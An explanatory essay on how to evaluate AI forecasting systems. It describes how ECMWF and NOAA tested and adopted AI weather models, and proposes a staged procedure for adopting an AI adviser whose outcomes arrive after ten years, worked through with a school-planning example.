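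Randomising who gets advice is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the advice helps, or when the organisers can't reach everyone at once and have to choose who goes first. Withholding a flood warning already known to save lives is unethical. When outcomes take ten years, the evaluator also has to keep the control group from getting similar advice for that long, while clients in that group are free to ask another AI system.

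#### Withheld forecasts

A forecaster can avoid influencing what happens by sealing her forecast and leaving it with a third party until the outcome is known. This suits a developer who wants to test a system before anyone relies on it, but it doesn't show whether the system's advice would have helped, since nobody received any. If the sealed forecast gives a high chance of a preventable disaster, keeping it secret is plainly wrong, so the developer should decide in advance what would justify opening it early.

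#### Comparison groups

Without a randomised trial, evaluators can compare clients who followed the advice with those who didn't, but the two groups usually differ in other ways. Companies that pay for an AI adviser may be richer or better managed, and those that ignore its warnings may have information that it lacked.

A fixed threshold can provide a fairer comparison. If a flood agency warns every town with a forecast risk above 30%, towns at 31% and 29% should be very similar except that only the first group gets a warning. The evaluator can compare the damage in the two groups without withholding any warning the agency would have sent. But she needs many towns close to the threshold, and she learns little about how warnings affect towns at 80%.

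None of these comparisons works for a decision that one country makes once, such as whether to leave a currency union, because no second country is the same in every other respect.

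## How weather services decide to put a forecasting system into use

Weather services regularly decide whether to rely on a new model. They mainly test whether it is better than the system they already run, in several rounds, each closer to real use than the one before.

### From research model to daily forecasts

ECMWF first tests each proposed change in a reduced version of its physics-based model, because full-size runs take a lot of computing power. It then merges the changes that help and tests the merged model at full resolution. The merged model needs its own tests because changes that help separately can interfere with one another. One upgrade combined 89 contributions and a later one 400 (Rourke and Sleigh, 2020). ECMWF's developers choose AI models in a similar way. They trained trial versions with a grid spacing of about 100 kilometres, retrained the most promising ones at about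 30 kilometres, and picked the final candidate after stricter tests (ECMWF, 2026).

Evaluators then run the candidate over a past season or year and compare it with the current system on the same dates. They put the results in a large grid called a scorecard. Each row is a variable, such as temperature at a certain height, and each column is a region and a type of score. Each cell has one small box for each delay, coloured blue if the candidate did better and red if it did worse.

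ECMWF's *Scorecard* for the 2026 version of its single-forecast AI model covers two forecasts a day from January to March, looking one to ten days ahead in 11 regions. It uses both observations and ECMWF's analysis, the centre's best estimate of the state of the atmosphere and the starting point for its forecasts. A frame around a box marks a difference significant at the 95% level.

A scorecard makes it harder to hide a weakness behind a good average, but people still have to interpret it. If two systems were equally good, about 50 boxes in 1,000 would get a frame by chance, often in clusters because neighbouring boxes depend on the same storms. The boxes are also unweighted, so evaluators must judge how many small gains in the upper atmosphere make up for worse wind forecasts near the ground.

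The service then runs the candidate live beside the current system, a step called parallel running. This can reveal practical problems, such as late data, that don't arise in tests on past weather. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Altintas, Kuilman and colleagues, 2026) gives the timetable for ECMWF's latest upgrade. In September 2025, the centre declared the new physics-based version ready for implementation. It tested this version for several more months and gave users test forecasts from 19 February 2026. The new AI versions had a shorter user trial, starting on 14 April. ECMWF told users to check that their software could handle the test forecasts but barred users from relying on them in their services. It switched all the systems over on 12 May.

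Forecasters also look at individual cases. At ECMWF they do this in daily reports, weekly weather discussions and quarterly evaluation meetings, according to Prates (2021). A forecaster may notice that a system predicts rain from a cloudless sky, even if the mistake hardly affects the average error.

Some of this procedure is formal. ECMWF has a written process for moving research into daily use, and it agrees its headline scores with its member states. Weather centres designated by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) exchange scores calculated to agreed standards. But the decision itself is a matter of judgement. ECMWF looks for results that are positive overall, and a new version can qualify by improving forecasts, making them more realistic or adding new products.

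ECMWF itself decides whether to put a forecasting system into use, as its research department hands the system over to its forecast department. Users can't block an upgrade, and the member states' Technical Advisory Committee only advises. The committee gave its assessment of ECMWF's first two AI systems in October 2025, when both were already in service.

### The European Centre's AI systems

Those two systems are AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time, and AIFS ENS, which makes an ensemble of 51. The table summarises the tests described in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) and *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025).

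| | AIFS Single | AIFS ENS |
|---|---|---|
| In service from | 25 February 2025 | 1 July 2025 |
| Main test period | All of 2023 | March 2024 to February 2025 |
| Gains over the physics-based system | 12–24 hours of extra skill several days ahead | Scores up to 25% better, mostly in the upper air |
| Known weaknesses | Too little heavy rain, too few clear or overcast skies, blurred forecasts | Worse wind forecasts near the ground, false traces of rain in deserts, too much spread |

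A gain of 24 hours means a seven-day forecast is about as accurate as a six-day forecast used to be. Both test periods came after the training data ended. AIFS Single had also been running live four times a day since October 2023 and had produced about 2,000 forecasts before its launch.

Its developers could have achieved better scores by training it more aggressively on longer forecasts, but this would have blurred the forecasts further. Moldovan and colleagues say they chose a "subjective compromise" between accuracy and realism.

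Results from daily use were similar to those from the tests. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that for most variables the AI systems' errors several days ahead were typically 5–15% lower than the physics-based system's. The AI systems also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones much better, but made the cyclones too weak. ECMWF publishes lists of such faults. One list, *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, includes weak winds around cyclones, occasional rain without cloud, and light rain over the Sahara on days when rain there looks impossible.

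One fault on that list became known only after the launch. At certain locations, including one in the English Fens and another in southern Mongolia, AIFS Single predicted rain day after day under clear skies. The excess was usually 1 or 2 millimetres a day but could reach 25. The developers traced it to a false link between soil moisture and rain, which the model had learned because they had given soil moisture too much weight in training. They cut that weight by a factor of 100 and retrained the model, and ECMWF put the corrected version into service on 31 July, five months after the launch. Errors at a handful of locations barely change an average over a hemisphere, so a fault like this could easily fail to show up on a scorecard.

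Before the upgrade of May 2026, ECMWF had improved its analysis, but the existing AI models got worse when they started from the new one. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the models' errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%. The models had learned from the old analysis, including its quirks. The developers solved most of the problem by training new versions partly on the new analysis, though a small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic. ECMWF then had to replace the physics-based and AI systems on the same day.

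Clare and colleagues also mention that the new AIFS Single represents rising and sinking air in the tropics much more realistically, although this did not directly improve its scores. A service that accepted models based only on their scores would have had no reason to want this change.

### The US weather service's AI systems

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather service's parent agency, launched three AI-based systems in December 2025. AIGFS makes a single forecast with a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast that NOAA retrained partly on its own data. AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 runs of similar models. HGEFS combines those with 31 runs of NOAA's physics-based ensemble. A 16-day AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart, according to *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui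 and colleagues, 2025).

NOAA had run demonstration versions live since May 2025, including during the Atlantic hurricane season. In their summary, written in October, Wang and colleagues give no dates for the tests on past weather and no pass marks, and refer readers to two technical notes for details. The main scores they list for the hybrid, HGEFS, include the ratio of spread to error and a skill score based on the CRPS. HGEFS did better than either of its two halves on all the major weather variables.

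Hurricanes were again the main weakness. AIGFS predicted their tracks better than the physics-based model five to six days ahead, but its intensity forecasts were "somewhat degraded". HGEFS also predicted intensity less well than the physics-based ensemble. Wang and colleagues expected a fuller review of the results at a meeting of NOAA's model evaluators a few weeks later.

NOAA's descriptions of the systems became more favourable over time. In October, Wang and colleagues called AIGEFS "comparable" to the physics-based ensemble. The December announcement, carried in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), cited early results showing 18 to 24 hours of extra skill. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* now lists the gain as a full day. According to NOAA's change log for December, two changes to AIGFS made its hurricane intensity forecasts comparable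 to the physics-based model's. This is hard to reconcile with the October summary of the same version. The systems may have improved, or the comparisons may have used different scores, but the announcements alone don't show which.

Regular public scores make such claims easier to check. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) announced verification pages for all three systems on 17 June, six months after the launch. Shi, Bentley and colleagues report in *Development of Operational Verification Capability for the NOAA Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast* that AIGFS predicted large-scale pressure patterns significantly better than the physics-based model and had less bias in near-surface temperature over the contiguous United States.

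### Why known faults did not prevent acceptance

Both services launched AI systems that they knew had trouble predicting cyclone intensity. This was reasonable, mainly because they kept the older physics-based systems running, so a forecaster can take a cyclone's path from the AI model and its intensity from the physics-based one. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics-based system "indispensable" for fine detail, since its grid spacing is 9 kilometres, compared with 31 kilometres for the AI systems.

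Errors also show quickly. Every forecast that ECMWF's AI systems issued on their first day could be checked against the weather within 15 days. The centre needed months to correct the false rain in the Fens, but a forecaster could see the error on any dry day. This made it sensible to learn some things after the launch. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan wrote in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that ECMWF could now begin to use forecasters' feedback to understand how the model handled individual events.

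If the AI system fails, forecasters can fall back on the physics-based one. The AI system can't take over if the physics-based model fails, because it starts every forecast from an analysis that ECMWF makes with that model. In the slides *ECMWF Updates* (2026), ECMWF's Tony McNally says that AI systems that don't depend on a physics-based one have not yet been proven in daily use.

Acceptance is also not permanent. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) found that AI models' lead over physics-based models tends to shrink unless developers retrain the AI models on recent data. ECMWF can detect this because it scores both kinds of system continuously.

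### The incentive to overstate performance

Quick outcomes also help discourage developers from exaggerating. Suppose a company earns an extra 1 million a year by overstating its system's accuracy, and loses 3 million when customers find out. The company loses about 2.8 million overall if they find out after two months, but gains 7 million if they find out after ten years, by which time the people who made the claim have probably moved to other jobs.

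Developers can also overstate performance by accident if they tune a system on the same years they use to test it, which creates artificial skill. Running the system live exposes this within months for weather forecasts, but would take a decade for ten-year forecasts.

The usual safeguard is independent verification, in which someone other than the developer scores the forecasts under rules the developer can't change. In practice, verification can be only partly independent. Weather centres follow common rules for the scores they exchange through the WMO, but they often judge forecasts against their own analyses. Haiden and colleagues point out that in the tropics a smoother analysis can help lower a centre's measured error. Comparing forecasts with weather balloon measurements reduces that advantage.

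ECMWF publishes an annual evaluation written by its own staff, but the process has some useful safeguards. The evaluators keep the set of charts consistent from year to year, so they can't quietly drop one that has started to look bad. They present the results to the Technical Advisory Committee, which represents the countries that fund and use the forecasts. In 2025 the committee praised the AI systems but also noted their cyclone problem and a small fall in skill over the previous 12 months.

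People outside ECMWF can also check the AI systems, because the centre has published the models. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* ranks AI and physics-based forecasts every day. Brightband, an AI weather company, has an interest in the results, but it scores the forecasts with an open toolkit that others can inspect.

Verifiers should also be careful about changing their methods to suit a new kind of system. Shi and colleagues plan to develop scores tailored to AI models, which could reveal faults that older scores miss. But Bröcker and colleagues warn that the needs of AI systems could start to shape verification, when verification should shape the systems. They also urge caution about the results so far, because AI weather models have been evaluated over a few years at best.

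An independent verifier can confirm when a forecast was made, keep anyone from altering it, and make sure that someone still intends to score it after the developer has lost interest, although the verifier can't shorten the wait for a ten-year outcome.

### A procedure for advice with ten-year outcomes

The following procedure adapts the weather services' process for adopting forecasting systems to an AI adviser. It is an original proposal, and nobody has tested it.

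1. Name a baseline. The client chooses the method that the adviser would replace, keeps it running, and records its forecasts on the same questions.
2. Archive forecasts before use. An outside body stores each forecast, the assumptions behind it and, if possible, a working copy of the system.
3. Fix the pass marks in advance. The client writes down which results the adviser must achieve, on which questions and by what date.
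4. Run the adviser in parallel. Staff make their decisions without seeing its output, so that the client can compare the two.
5. Start with limited and reversible uses. The client caps how much money or harm can depend on the adviser at each stage.
6. Set review dates and withdrawal triggers. The client decides beforehand what would make it stop using the adviser.

Fixed pass marks matter more for AI advice with long-delayed outcomes than for weather forecasts. ECMWF can rely on a judgement that results are positive overall, because a mistake would become obvious within weeks. A client who is keen to use an AI adviser can find something encouraging in almost any mixed set of results, and may not discover the mistake for ten years. The pass marks can cover outcomes that arrive soon, hindcasts, logical consistency and accounting checks, but meeting them doesn't prove that the adviser is accurate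 ten years ahead.

The client should also treat a new version of the adviser as a new system and run it beside the old one before switching. The same applies when an important data source changes, even if it improves, as ECMWF's experience with its improved analysis shows.

#### An example: school places in 2037

Suppose a county has to plan primary-school places in 60 districts. Its planners project pupil numbers from births and recent migration, and this method is the baseline. An AI adviser offers forecasts up to 2037 and recommends where to build schools.

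In January 2027 an outside auditor archives both sets of forecasts for every September until 2037. The county also commits itself to this plan:

| Period | What the adviser may influence | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | Nothing | Its average error is unlikely to be more than 0.2 percentage points worse than the baseline's |
| 2029–2032 | Temporary classrooms and options to buy land, up to 3 million a year | Its 90% ranges for 2032, archived in 2027, contain the actual number of pupils in at least 45 districts |
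| From 2033 | Permanent buildings, if planners also make a separate case for each one | Review every two years |

A well-calibrated adviser's ranges should contain the actual number in about 54 of the 60 districts. The pass mark is lower than 54 because one unexpected wave of migration could put the actual numbers for several districts outside their ranges at once.

The county will stop using the adviser if its average error over any two years exceeds the baseline's by more than 1 point, or if the supplier changes the model without a new parallel run. The planners can then return to their own method immediately because they have kept using it every year.

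By the end of 2028, the planners' forecasts have been wrong by 4.0% on average and the adviser's by 3.5%. There are 120 results, but they count as only about 55 independent ones because districts share the same economy. If the differences between their errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the 95% range for the adviser's advantage runs from about 0 to 1 percentage point. The county can't be confident that the adviser is better, but the adviser is unlikely to be much worse, so it passes and the county can let it influence decisions about temporary classrooms.

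In 2029 the adviser gives a 70% chance that one district will need a new school by 2037, while the planners' method implies 20%. The school would cost 12 million whether the county built it now or after 2032. Waiting would cost another 2 million for temporary classrooms and an option on the land. Most of the children who will be at primary school in 2037 will have been born by 2032, so suppose the county will know by then whether it needs the school.

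If the adviser is right, waiting will cost 2 + 0.7 × 12 = 10.4 million on average. If the planners are right, it will cost 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.4 million on average. Both are less than the 12 million cost of building now, and waiting is cheaper unless the chance of needing the school is above 83%. The county can therefore wait without deciding whose forecast to believe.
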